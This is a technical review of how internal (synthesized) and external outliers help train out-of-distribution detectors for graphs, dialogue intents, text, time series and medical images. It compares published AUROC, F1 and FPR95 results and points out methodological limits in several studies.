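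The last component controls how random the agent's moves are. The target randomness is proportional to $e^{-(d-\bar r)^2/2\bar r^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest cluster centre and $\bar r$ is the average cluster radius. It is highest at $d = \bar r$, falls to 61% of the maximum at twice the average radius, and falls to 1% at four times. The agent therefore explores most around the edges of clusters, where outliers should be most useful for learning the boundary.

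Sun and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including HGOE, for choosing outliers by fixed rules such as distance, but the reward in PGOS is itself a fixed function of distance. It doesn't measure whether an outlier improves the detector, and it is zero for every point outside the margins. Drawing points at random inside the sphere and discarding any within a margin would produce points with the same reward. This would be slow in high-dimensional spaces, but it would be the right comparison for judging what the learned policy adds.

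Across ten dataset pairs, PGOS had the best average rank among 16 methods and the highest AUROC on five of them. It raised GOOD-D's AUROC on every pair, by 11 percentage points on average. Some detectors that train without outliers still beat PGOS on particular pairs. On BBBP/BACE, SIGNET reached 91.4%, compared with 87.4% for PGOS and 73.2% for GOOD-D.

The ablation removes one part of PGOS at a time. On IMDB-M/IMDB-B, the AUROCs were:

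| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.4% |
| Without pushing prototypes apart | 83.7% |
| Without distance-based randomness | 82.0% |
| Without prototype training | 81.6% |
| Without the learned policy | 76.8% |

Removing the policy did the most damage. On BZR/COX2, a pair of molecular datasets, it lowered AUROC by 17.3%, from 94.8% to about 78%.

Without the policy, the results are close to those of GOOD-D with no outliers, which scored 78.2% on the IMDB pair and 75.8% on BZR/COX2. The description of the ablation doesn't make clear what replaces the policy. If nothing does, the drop measures the value of having outliers at all. If random noise around the midpoint between two clusters replaces it, as in one of the paper's visual comparisons, then those simpler outliers were nearly useless. Both readings support using internal outliers, but only the second supports choosing their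 location carefully.

### Comparing HGOE with PGOS

PGOS and HGOE are natural rivals, since one relies on internal outliers alone and the other on both kinds. But Sun and colleagues don't include HGOE among their baselines. The next best comparison is between each method and GOOD-D as measured in the same paper:

| Dataset pair | GOOD-D in HGOE's experiments | HGOE | GOOD-D in PGOS's experiments | PGOS |
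|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES/PROTEIN | 60.2% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 68.9% |
| IMDB-M/IMDB-B | 79.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 85.4% |
| Tox21/SIDER | 65.0% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| FreeSolv/ToxCast | 78.8% | 82.9% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

PGOS improved on its baseline by 7 to 12 points, and HGOE improved on its own by 3 to 4. On the first three pairs, the two baselines are within about three points of each other, and PGOS also has the higher final AUROC.

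The gains reported in the two papers are not safely comparable. On FreeSolv/ToxCast, GOOD-D without any outliers had an AUROC of 78.8% in He and colleagues' paper but 64.8% in the PGOS paper. PGOS had the larger gain, but its final AUROC was below 78.8%. The baselines could differ because the papers divided the graphs into training and test sets differently or because one paper tuned GOOD-D less well, and a method has more room to improve a weak baseline than a strong one.

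The Tox21/SIDER result is harder to dismiss, because PGOS started from a slightly stronger baseline than HGOE and still gained more than twice as much. This suggests well-made internal outliers can be at least as useful as HGOE's combination. If so, internal outliers may contribute little in HGOE because of how it makes them. The obvious next experiment is to add external graphs to PGOS to see whether they still help when the internal outliers are well made.

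### Outliers for single nodes

Some detectors flag individual nodes in one large graph, such as papers on an unfamiliar topic in a citation network. Each node's features then depend partly on its neighbours, which may be ID or OOD.

Internal outliers for graphs can also be feature vectors. GOLD, for instance, trains a generator to imitate the features of ID nodes while the detector learns to separate the generated vectors from the real ones. Cai and colleagues tested it and seven other detectors on artificial graphs of 1,200 nodes. When they changed only how node features vary together, only the connections, or both, every detector scored between 48.9% and 51.5%, which is chance level. With nodes from new classes, the detectors scored between 45.1% and 63.6%, while a simple density model fitted to the ID node features reached about 80%. Generated outliers evidently don't guarantee that a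 detector will pick up a difference, even one that is visible in the data. Cai and colleagues conclude from their survey that the value of training outliers depends on how well they correspond to what the detector should reject.

### Outliers from a language model

When nodes have text, a language model can supply the outliers. In *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this on three citation networks and a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science. They held out some topics as OOD and used GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

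The identifier method gives the model the texts of 200 random unlabelled nodes from the graph and the names of the ID classes. If a node's text matches none of these classes, the model outputs "none", and the node becomes a training outlier. The generator method prompts the model to write new titles and abstracts, ten for each OOD class. A sentence encoder turns these texts into node features.

Training adds a penalty to the classification loss. For an outlier score $S$, with one margin for ID nodes and another for outliers, the penalty is

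$$\frac{1}{|V_I|}\sum_{i\in V_I}\max\big(0,\,S_i-s_{\text{id}}\big)^2+\frac{1}{|V_O|}\sum_{j\in V_O}\max\big(0,\,s_{\text{ood}}-S_j\big)^2$$

where $V_I$ is the set of labelled ID nodes and $V_O$ the set of outliers. With margins of −5 and −1, an ID node that scores −3 contributes 4 before averaging, and an outlier that scores −4 contributes 9. An ID node below −5 or an outlier above −1 contributes nothing, so training concentrates on nodes that are still on the wrong side of their margin.

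The AUROCs were as follows, where "best without outliers" and "best with real OOD nodes" each take the best of several methods:

| Dataset | Best without outliers | Identifier | Generator | Best with real OOD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Citeseer | 77.6% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| PubMed | 66.3% | 89.9% | 79.1% | 88.5% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.2% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

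The gain is large on PubMed and between one and four points elsewhere. On Wiki-CS, ordinary OE with real OOD nodes has a substantial advantage that isn't apparent from AUROC. With a threshold that catches 95% of OOD nodes, the detector wrongly flagged 77% of ID nodes with the identifier's outliers and 73% with the generator's, but 42% with ordinary OE. Training on real OOD nodes doesn't by itself explain this advantage, because GNNSafe++, which also trains on them, wrongly flagged 77%.

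The language model's labels are noisy. When Xu and colleagues used it to sort 500 ID and 500 OOD nodes from each dataset, it labelled 72% to 84% of them correctly, with the best result on PubMed. They suggest that its mistakes may act as hard examples near the boundary. That is possible, but an ID node labelled as an outlier is still a false outlier. On PubMed, the identifier's outliers lowered classification accuracy by about three points compared with GNNSafe, a detector trained without outliers.

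A few generated texts were enough to improve detection on PubMed, a graph with nearly 20,000 nodes. AUROC rose from 59.5% with no generated texts to 66.9% with two, 76.7% with five and 80.4% with 20. But PubMed has only three classes, all about diabetes, and only one of them was OOD. The generator was given the name of that class, so the 20 abstracts covered the topic that the detector had to flag in the test. The result doesn't show that 20 texts would prepare a detector for topics that nobody had named in advance.

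The identifier has a related advantage because it draws its outliers from the same graph as the test nodes, although it isn't given the names of the OOD classes. About 39% of PubMed's nodes belong to the OOD class, so a random sample of 200 nodes contains roughly 80 real examples of it. The method needs no human labels for OOD nodes, but it still uses OOD nodes in training. This is reasonable when the whole graph is available during training, as the experiments assume, but the identifier can't prepare a detector for kinds of nodes that aren't yet in the graph.

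Neither method produces outliers that are clearly internal or external. The generated texts have an external source, a language model trained on other data, but their content can be very close to the ID data. The identified nodes come from the same graph as the ID data but are not ID themselves. Their usefulness on PubMed probably depends more on how well they match the test outliers than on whether their source is internal or external.

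The generated nodes also lack realistic connections. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues only added the new nodes' features to the existing ones and left better ways of connecting the nodes for future work. In a citation network, where nearly every real paper cites others or is cited, a model might learn to recognise nodes without neighbours instead of unfamiliar topics. LLMGuard, a newer method that Cai and colleagues describe, has a language model write difficult outlier texts and addresses this problem by predicting which existing nodes each text should connect to.

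## Training on both kinds for text

In 2021, Zhan and colleagues also tested whether internal and external outliers complement each other in out-of-scope intent detection, the task of recognising requests that fit none of a dialogue system's known intents. A banking assistant's known intents, for example, might include checking a balance and transferring money. The researchers trained a classifier on each kind of outlier alone and on both together.

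### Blending requests with different intents

Their method has four steps:

1. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, turns each request into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. For an internal outlier, pick two requests with different intents and compute $h_{\text{out}} = \theta h_a + (1-\theta)h_b$, with $\theta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This kind of weighted average is called a convex combination.
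3. For external outliers, draw from about 500,000 sentences in a question-answering dataset and two review datasets, and encode them with BERT.
4. Train a small network on these vectors to choose between the $K$ known intents and an extra class, "unknown", which is the label of every outlier.

The training loss also updates BERT, so the features and the blends made from them change during training. After training, the classifier flags a request whenever "unknown" is its top class.

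Suppose the vectors have two dimensions instead of 768, with a balance request at (4, 1) and a transfer request at (0, 3). With a weight of 0.25 on the balance request, the outlier is

$$0.25\,(4, 1) + 0.75\,(0, 3) = (1,\ 2.5)$$

which is 1.1 from the transfer request and 3.4 from the balance request. If both intents form tight clusters, the outlier lies in the gap between them. A weight of 0.02 gives (0.08, 2.96), less than 0.1 from the transfer request, which is almost certainly a false outlier. And if requests to pay a bill cluster around (2, 2), a weight of 0.5 puts the outlier in the middle of that third intent.

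Zhan and colleagues consider blends with a weight near 0 or 1 useful because they force the classifier to draw a precise boundary. But when weights are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, one blend in ten has a weight below 0.05 or above 0.95, which puts it very close to one of its two original requests. Many of these blends probably look just like valid requests.

### What each kind contributed

The ablation uses CLINC150, a dataset with 22,500 requests for 150 intents and 1,200 more that fit none of them. Zhan and colleagues randomly chose some intents as known and trained only on those. The test combined requests for known intents, requests for the remaining intents and the 1,200 out-of-scope requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged requests that are unknown) and recall (the share of unknown requests that the classifier flags).

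| Intents known | Training outliers | Accuracy | F1 on unknown requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 19.79% | – |
| 25% | External | 37.55% | 36.91% |
| 25% | Internal | 81.96% | 87.80% |
| 25% | Both | 88.44% | 92.35% |
| 50% | None | 38.78% | – |
| 50% | External | 48.62% | 28.82% |
| 50% | Internal | 83.12% | 85.03% |
| 50% | Both | 88.33% | 90.30% |
| 75% | None | 57.43% | – |
| 75% | External | 69.61% | 48.29% |
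| 75% | Internal | 84.16% | 80.36% |
| 75% | Both | 88.08% | 86.28% |

The rows without outliers are a poor baseline because that classifier cannot reject a request. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 25% of intents are known, only 1,140 of the 5,700 requests in this test have a known intent. A classifier that rejects nothing can therefore reach at most 20% accuracy.

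A fairer baseline is a BERT classifier trained only on known intents, followed by an algorithm that flags points in unusually sparse regions. Its F1 on unknown requests was 83.04%, 84.19% and 83.12% with 25%, 50% and 75% of intents known, respectively. Training with external outliers alone scored far lower. Training with internal outliers alone scored higher than the baseline at 25% and 50% but lower at 75%, and training with both kinds scored higher at all three.

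With 25% of intents known, the external-only classifier's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about 23% of unknown requests and wrongly flagged very few known ones. This fits the coverage argument, since distant outliers don't cover the region near the known intents. But some of the failure may come from the decision rule. Flagging requests at a lower "unknown" probability would have caught more of the unknown ones. The ablation doesn't include AUROC, which would show how well the classifier ranked unknown requests above known ones.

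Adding external outliers to internal ones raised F1 by 4.5 to 6 points, even though external outliers did so badly alone. A likely reason is that each blend lies on a line between two ID requests, so it is always inside the convex hull of the ID data, while external sentences can cover some of the space outside it.

The fall in F1 from 92.35% to 86.28% as more intents became known could be due to the smaller share of unknown requests in the test, even if detection got no harder. Unknown requests make up 80% of the test when 25% of intents are known, but about 41% when 75% are known. A detector that catches 90% of unknown requests and wrongly flags 10% of known ones would have an F1 of about 94% on the first mix and 88% on the second.

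### Whether the comparison favours internal outliers

A default training batch contains roughly four internal outliers for each external one. To check whether this ratio explains the gap, Zhan and colleagues trained with only one kind at a time and varied the number of outliers. Even a few dozen external outliers helped, but the gain stayed much smaller than with internal outliers, however many they added. The ratio therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap.

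The choice of test outliers may matter more. With 25% of intents known, 74% of the unknown test requests are for held-out intents from the same dataset. A held-out banking intent probably lies close to the known banking intents, where many blends fall, while a restaurant review probably lies much further away. The results combine the held-out intents with the 1,200 out-of-scope requests, so external outliers may have been more useful for those requests.

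Too many internal outliers can also reduce accuracy. On Banking, a dataset of customer questions to a bank, Zhan and colleagues used 100 ID requests and 100 external outliers per batch and raised the number of internal outliers from 0 to 5,000. Accuracy was similar over a wide range, including the default of 400, but dropped significantly at 5,000. They suggest that this happens because some blends fall inside known intents.

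However, the share of blends that do so doesn't depend on how many the method generates. What changes is their total weight in training. With $n_{\text{ID}}$ ID requests and $n_{\text{out}}$ internal outliers per batch, and leaving the external outliers aside, an ideal classifier's probability that a request is ID is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{ID}}}\cdot\dfrac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}}$$

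Suppose the density of blends at a valid request is 2% of the ID density. With 400 blends per batch, $q$ is 0.93, so the overlap does little harm. With 5,000, $q$ is 0.50, and the classifier has no basis for accepting or rejecting the request.

The source of the external outliers made little difference. On CLINC150, replacing the 500,000 sentences with bank customers' questions or programming questions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But these tests kept the internal outliers, which account for most of the benefit, so the source could still matter when external outliers are the only kind. The banking questions gave the best accuracy with 25% of intents known and the worst with 50% and 75%. This may be because CLINC150 has banking intents of its own, so more of the banking questions matched known intents as the number of known intents grew, but the differences are too small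 to be sure.

### Newer detectors with equal numbers of both

These results are from 2021 and used BERT, but later detectors still use the same two kinds of outliers. Zawbaa and colleagues' detector, DETER, combines the features of two sentence encoders. One is general-purpose, and the other is trained on unlabelled CLINC150 text to reconstruct damaged sentences. Both encoders stay fixed while a small network learns to classify their output, so this stage trains 1.5 million parameters, compared with 125 million in Zhan and colleagues' method. DETER worked best with about 500 internal and 500 external outliers. It also flags a request if the highest class probability is below 0.7.

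*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) extends this detector and uses 500 outliers of each kind per epoch. On CLINC150, its F1 on unknown requests was 98.59%, 96.52% and 92.52% when 25%, 50% and 75% of intents were known. Zhan and colleagues' method scored 90.27%, 84.25% and 79.59% in the same comparison.

The choice of encoder seems to affect DROID's performance more than the number of outliers does. On Banking, increasing the outliers from 100 to 500 of each kind raised F1 on unknown requests by 1.4 to 4.2 points. Replacing the encoder adapted to CLINC150 with an unadapted one lowered that score by 5.7 to 14.1 points. In another experiment, Rashwan and colleagues increased both kinds from 10 to 1,000 each, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. They conclude that internal outliers are particularly effective, but this experiment can't show that, because the numbers of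 internal and external outliers always rose together.

The test itself may also be flawed. Zawbaa and colleagues write that they used unselected intents and synthetic outliers as out-of-scope examples in training and validation. With 25% of intents known, the data tables for both detectors list 11,200 requests for unselected intents as unknown training data, and the test treats these same intents as unfamiliar. If the classifier trained on them, its high scores reflect ordinary classification of familiar intents. But Rashwan and colleagues also describe these intents as held out, so it is unclear whether the classifier trained on them. Zhan and colleagues state that they did not expose their model to any test outliers.

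### Detectors without training outliers

Rashwan and colleagues also compared Zhan and colleagues' method with DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each known intent and trains without outliers. The average F1 on unknown requests was:

| Dataset | Both kinds of outliers (Zhan and colleagues) | No outliers (DA-ADB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 84.70% | 89.77% |
| Banking | 71.71% | 79.29% |
| StackOverflow (programming questions) | 49.71% | 85.35% |

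The gap on StackOverflow is probably overstated, since Zhan and colleagues had reported F1 scores between 65% and 75% for their method on that dataset. Even so, a good boundary around the known intents can evidently compete with training on outliers.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) also uses boundaries but splits each intent into two clusters, because people express the same intent in different ways. A cluster's radius is the average distance of its training requests from the centre, plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The detector flags any request that falls outside every cluster. It had a higher F1 on out-of-scope requests than seven earlier methods, including DA-ADB, but the comparison didn't include a method trained on both kinds of outliers.

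General-purpose language models can detect out-of-scope requests without training on the known intents. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of all 150 CLINC150 intents and let it answer "out of scope". It caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on labelled examples of both in-scope and out-of-scope requests, and it caught 58.1%.

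Part of this gap comes from how often each model flags a request. The reported F1 scores of 85.0% for Claude and 73.0% for RoBERTa imply precisions of about 84% and 98%. With a lower threshold for flagging, RoBERTa would catch more out-of-scope requests but also raise more false alarms. RoBERTa's median response time was 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 981 for Claude.

### Perturbing one text instead of blending two

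Text classifiers outside dialogue systems can also train on both kinds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) uses sentences from Wikipedia as external outliers. It makes each internal outlier by taking the embedding of an ID text (the numbers that BERT receives for its words) and moving each coordinate by up to 0.01 in the direction that most increases the classification loss. This is meant to put the outlier just off the data manifold. A smaller change might leave it too close to valid text, while a larger one makes it too easy to recognize to be useful.

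Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes instead of probabilities. The outlier score is the vacuity, which measures how little evidence there is in total:

$$\text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

Suppose a film review gets 49 units of evidence for "positive" and 49 for "negative". Each class has a probability of 50%, and the vacuity is 0.02. A text with no evidence for either class also has probabilities of 50%, but its vacuity is 1. Vacuity can therefore separate a mixed review from an unfamiliar text, which the top-class probability can't do. Training lowers vacuity on ID texts and raises it on both kinds of outliers.

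The average AUROC over five test datasets was:

| ID data | No outliers | External | Internal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 68.9% | 99.1% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Questions | 68.3% | 99.5% | 82.7% | 99.4% |
| Film reviews | 69.0% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

External outliers did better than internal ones on two of the three ID datasets, the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues found, so neither source is always better for text. Either of two differences from their study could explain the conflicting results. The test outliers came from other datasets instead of held-out classes, and the internal outliers were perturbed texts instead of blends.

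For the film-review classifier, internal outliers helped most with reviews from IMDB. The AUROC on these was 79.5% with external outliers alone, 95.9% with internal outliers alone, and 97.7% with both. But IMDB reviews are also film reviews, so a classifier of positive and negative opinions should still work on them, and a detector that flags them is probably responding to style or length. On three of the other four test sets, training on both kinds did worse than training on the better one alone.

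Two failures help show what makes a text outlier useful. Hu and Khan found that sentences made of random words didn't improve detection, perhaps because they contain no useful meaning. Perturbed embeddings helped BERT, whose pretrained embeddings contain richer features, but didn't significantly help simpler recurrent networks.

### Adding more external texts

The AP-OOD experiments show how detection changes with the number of external texts when there are no internal outliers. Hofmann and colleagues studied a model that summarises BBC news articles and used texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, as the external outliers. The test outliers were articles from other news sources, forum posts and casual dialogues.

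AP-OOD keeps information about individual words that an average would lose. Suppose each normal text has one word vector near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while each outlier has one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them. AP-OOD instead learns which words to give more weight.

Without external texts, AP-OOD's FPR95 averaged 4.67%. With 10,000, it fell to 0.11%, and detection generally improved as the number of texts grew. On the forum posts and dialogues, most of the detectors in the comparison were nearly perfect with as few as eight external texts. A plain classifier trained on the same ID texts and 10,000 external texts had an average FPR95 of 0.97%, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on AP-OOD's design.

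More texts don't make up for unsuitable ones. Hofmann and colleagues also tested an English-to-French translation model, using 100,000 texts from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, as outliers. FPR95 was:

| Test texts | Without external texts | With external texts |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film and TV subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Legal | 89.2% | 95.9% |
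| Average over eight test sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

The average does not show the clear loss on medical texts or the smaller one on legal texts. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the external data determines the shape of the boundary, and that this shape may not suit the inputs the detector later receives.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the outliers, so they don't have to find a suitable dataset. On nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, including some for toxicity and sentiment classification, this greatly reduced false positives, in some cases to zero. But someone still has to choose what the model writes about, and a poor choice could presumably leave the same kind of gap that ParaCrawl left for medical texts.

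## Which kind helps against which shift

Internal outliers did far better than external ones on CLINC150, while on graphs the two kinds did about equally well. The kind of test outlier may explain more of this difference than the type of data does. Recognising an unseen dog breed is a different problem from recognising that a skin classifier has received an X-ray, and different training outliers may help with each.

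### Near-OOD classes

Geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (GCOS) makes internal outliers that are meant for near-OOD detection. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, start at the mean feature vector of a class and move in a direction in which that class hardly varies, so that even a short move gives an unusual point. For each class, the method works as follows:

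1. Find the principal components of recent features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them.
2. Drop the leading directions that together explain 90% of the variance, and keep the rest.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of held-out ID features from the class mean, and note the 95th and 99th percentiles.
4. Move from the class mean along a kept direction, forwards or backwards, to a point whose squared distance is between those percentiles.

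Suppose a class in the plane is centred at (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The horizontal direction accounts for 99% of the variance, so the method keeps only the vertical one. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the percentiles are about 6.0 and 9.2, so the outlier lies 0.24 to 0.30 above or below the centre. In ordinary distance, the outlier is closer to the centre than about four fifths of the ID points are. If another class is centred at (−4, 0), the method places no outliers in the gap between the two classes, whereas VOS would place some there.

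When the feature space has many dimensions, these outliers may be more unusual than the percentiles suggest. The networks in the main experiments have 128 features. If those features were Gaussian, a point on a single kept direction would have to be 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and exactly average in all the others. An ID input could plausibly be that far from the mean in total, but not with all of the distance in one direction.

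Training then separates the outliers from the ID data by their energy score, which should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. The loss as printed would instead push the outliers' scores lower than those of the ID data, probably because of a missing minus sign.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four problems where the test outliers come from the same field as the ID data. The AUROCs were:

| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | VOS | GCOS | GCOS, mean of five runs |
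|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The digits in swapped colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Intact industrial products | Defective ones | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Retinas graded for diabetic disease | Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

GCOS averages 93.5% in the main results, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 92.0% for NCIS, a successor to Dream-OOD that generates whole images. GCOS's five-run means average 91.4%, still well above VOS but slightly below NCIS. On digits and dogs, these means are below the single figures reported for VOS. The dog test has only 100 ID images, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

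The eye diseases are the most convincing case. When Karzanov and Detyniecki trained with VOS's loss and changed only the outliers, AUROC on the retinal images rose from 70.5% to 80.1%. The same change made almost no difference on dogs and lowered AUROC on digits from 94.7% to 93.2%.

The advantage also disappears on the usual near-OOD test for small photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, GCOS had an AUROC of 82.5% and VOS 87.1%. With the datasets swapped, GCOS had 72.5% and VOS 76.5%. Placing outliers in low-variance directions therefore helps with some near-OOD problems and hurts with others, and the experiments don't show how to predict which. None of them used external outliers.

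*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) compares outliers made from ID images with external ones. Its "adaptive" outliers start from an ID image and a description of something similar, such as "nail" or "broken screw" for a picture of a screw. The method adds noise to the image, and a diffusion model then removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards the description. A filter discards results that still match the original label too well. The source of these outliers is mixed, because the starting image is internal but the diffusion model and CLIP learned from millions of other images.

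The training set-up is unusual. In the comparison, each detector learns one class as ID, and the dataset's other classes or abnormal images serve as test outliers. Training is adversarial, as in ATOM. This protects against attacks but usually makes a detector worse on unaltered images. The AUROCs on unaltered images were:

| ID data | ImageNet | ID images mixed with ImageNet | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
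| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 59.4% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.0% | 59.6% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | 93.0% | 74.2% | 95.6% |
| Industrial products (MVTec) | 64.6% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Head scans (Head-CT) | 61.8% | 54.4% | 87.3% |
| Chest X-rays (Covid19) | 62.7% | 69.2% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-10, adaptive outliers had no advantage over a random sample of ImageNet, but on head scans they had an advantage of more than 25 points. ImageNet has many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so a random sample already includes outliers close to the ID data, but it has little that resembles a head scan. On MVTec, the adaptive outliers did worse than the random sample, even though their descriptions included scratches, cracks and holes, the kinds of fault this dataset tests for. Closeness to the ID data evidently isn't enough when the differences are small and local.

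Mixing ID images with ImageNet did worse than plain ImageNet on five of the six datasets, although such mixtures had helped MixOE detect unseen birds and cars. The difference may come from how the mixtures were labeled. MixOE gives a mixture that is 95% ID almost the full ID label. Mirzaei and colleagues put their generated outliers in a separate outlier class, and if they did the same with the mixtures, such a mixture would be labeled an outlier despite being almost entirely ID.

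Their measure of outlier quality fits this explanation. It rises when outliers are varied and close to the ID data. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures scored 3.34, slightly above ImageNet's 3.21, but their AUROC was 28 points lower. The measure can't detect when a supposed outlier is really an ID image. Its scores also compare poorly across datasets. ImageNet outliers scored 0.15 for digits and 1.74 for head scans, but detection was much better for digits.

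### Far-OOD data

On far-OOD data, GCOS is about as good as VOS. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 90.2% on textures and 92.3% on scenes from Places, compared with 88.3% and 89.1% for VOS, but its FPR95 was slightly worse on both. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, GCOS did better than VOS on textures and worse on Places. ASH, which only adjusts the activations of a trained network, beat both GCOS and VOS on textures with an AUROC of 83.6%. On 100 ImageNet classes, GCOS and VOS averaged 94.3% and 94.1%. Placing nearby outliers differently barely changed far-OOD detection in these tests, although in principle a boundary close to the ID data should also exclude everything further out.

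Mirzaei and colleagues ran two other tests that show how the value of nearby outliers depends on the test. In one, the detector trained on 60% of a dataset's classes and had to flag the rest. In the other, it trained on the whole dataset and had to flag images from other datasets, most of them far-OOD. ALOE and ATD are adversarially trained detectors that use Tiny ImageNet as external outliers. The AUROCs on unaltered images were:

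| Detector | CIFAR-10, unseen classes | CIFAR-10, other datasets | CIFAR-100, unseen classes | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 52.4% | 97.8% | 49.8% | 79.3% |
| ATD | 49.0% | 94.3% | 50.5% | 87.7% |
| RODEO | 79.6% | 93.2% | 64.1% | 88.1% |

Of the three methods, only RODEO did much better than chance on unseen classes, but it had no consistent advantage on other datasets. The methods differ in more than their outliers, so the table can't isolate their effect. The test datasets also include Tiny ImageNet, which may favour the two detectors that train on it. Even so, the pattern fits the idea that outliers close to the ID data matter mainly for near-OOD detection.

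A benchmark for time series, such as heart traces and motion-sensor readings, tests whether external outliers of one kind help against the other. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used 158 datasets from two archives, UCR (one channel) and UEA (several channels). Each dataset was the ID data in turn. The others were near-OOD if they recorded the same type of signal and far-OOD if they didn't. For tests on near-OOD data, the training outliers were far from the ID data, and for tests on far-OOD data they were near. This prevents a detector from training on the type of shift that it will face. FPR95 was:

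| Test data | Training outliers | Without outliers | With outliers | With outliers and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | Far | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| UEA, near-OOD | Far | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UCR, far-OOD | Near | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA, far-OOD | Near | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Far outliers helped with near-OOD data, but the gain on UCR was marginal. Wan and colleagues' OE results on 200 ImageNet classes were similar: external outliers raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.2 points. The outliers in the time-series benchmark also lowered the F1 score for classifying ID data, from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

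Near outliers made far-OOD detection worse overall on UEA, although FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five largest signal types. It rose from 1.3% to 5.6% for the mixed group of remaining types. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the pool of near outliers was smaller and less varied than the pool of far ones. The lack of variety could therefore explain the result just as well as the outliers' nearness, and the improvement with MixOE is consistent with that. No experiment in the benchmark uses the same type of shift for training and testing, so the results can't show whether near outliers would have helped more with near-OOD data than far ones did.

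How the network trained on the outliers mattered more than the outliers themselves. The same far outliers helped a little with Lunardi and colleagues' loss, which pushes the outliers' features away from the ID features and from each other, but made detection worse with the ordinary OE loss. With the OE loss and the top-class probability as the score, FPR95 on near-OOD data was 72.6% on UCR and 76.1% on UEA, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

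### A change of imaging modality

Medical classifiers can receive the wrong type of image, such as a chest X-ray sent to a skin lesion classifier. Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) call this a modality shift in *Know Your Space* and test it separately from unseen classes, such as a new disease in the same type of image.

All the outliers come from the training data, so they are all internal, but they differ in location. Feature outliers, made as in VOS, are improbable points at the edge of a class. Pixel outliers are severely corrupted training images. Some are cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, and others are passed through large random filters. They keep little of the original content and are much further from the ID data than the feature outliers are.

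Narayanaswamy and colleagues also varied the inliers, the extra training examples with the ID label. Some were altered images, but for their own method they used improbable points from the edge of each class in feature space. VOS would label these points as outliers, but the researchers argue that labelling them as ID helps the network generalise beyond typical examples.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the ten ID datasets. Every row uses the same network, loss and training settings except the first, which shows G-ODIN, a method that needs no outliers.

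| Extra inliers | Outliers | Modality shift | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (G-ODIN) | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| None | Features | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| None | Pixels | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Pixels | Features | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Pixels | Pixels | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Features | Pixels | 98.5% | 86.5% |

For modality shifts, pixel outliers beat feature outliers by 22 points without extra inliers and by about 10 when altered images were added as inliers. Feature outliers alone did worse than G-ODIN. Pixel outliers would be expected to do better if distant outliers are the useful ones for a distant shift. Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the pixel outliers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of distance.

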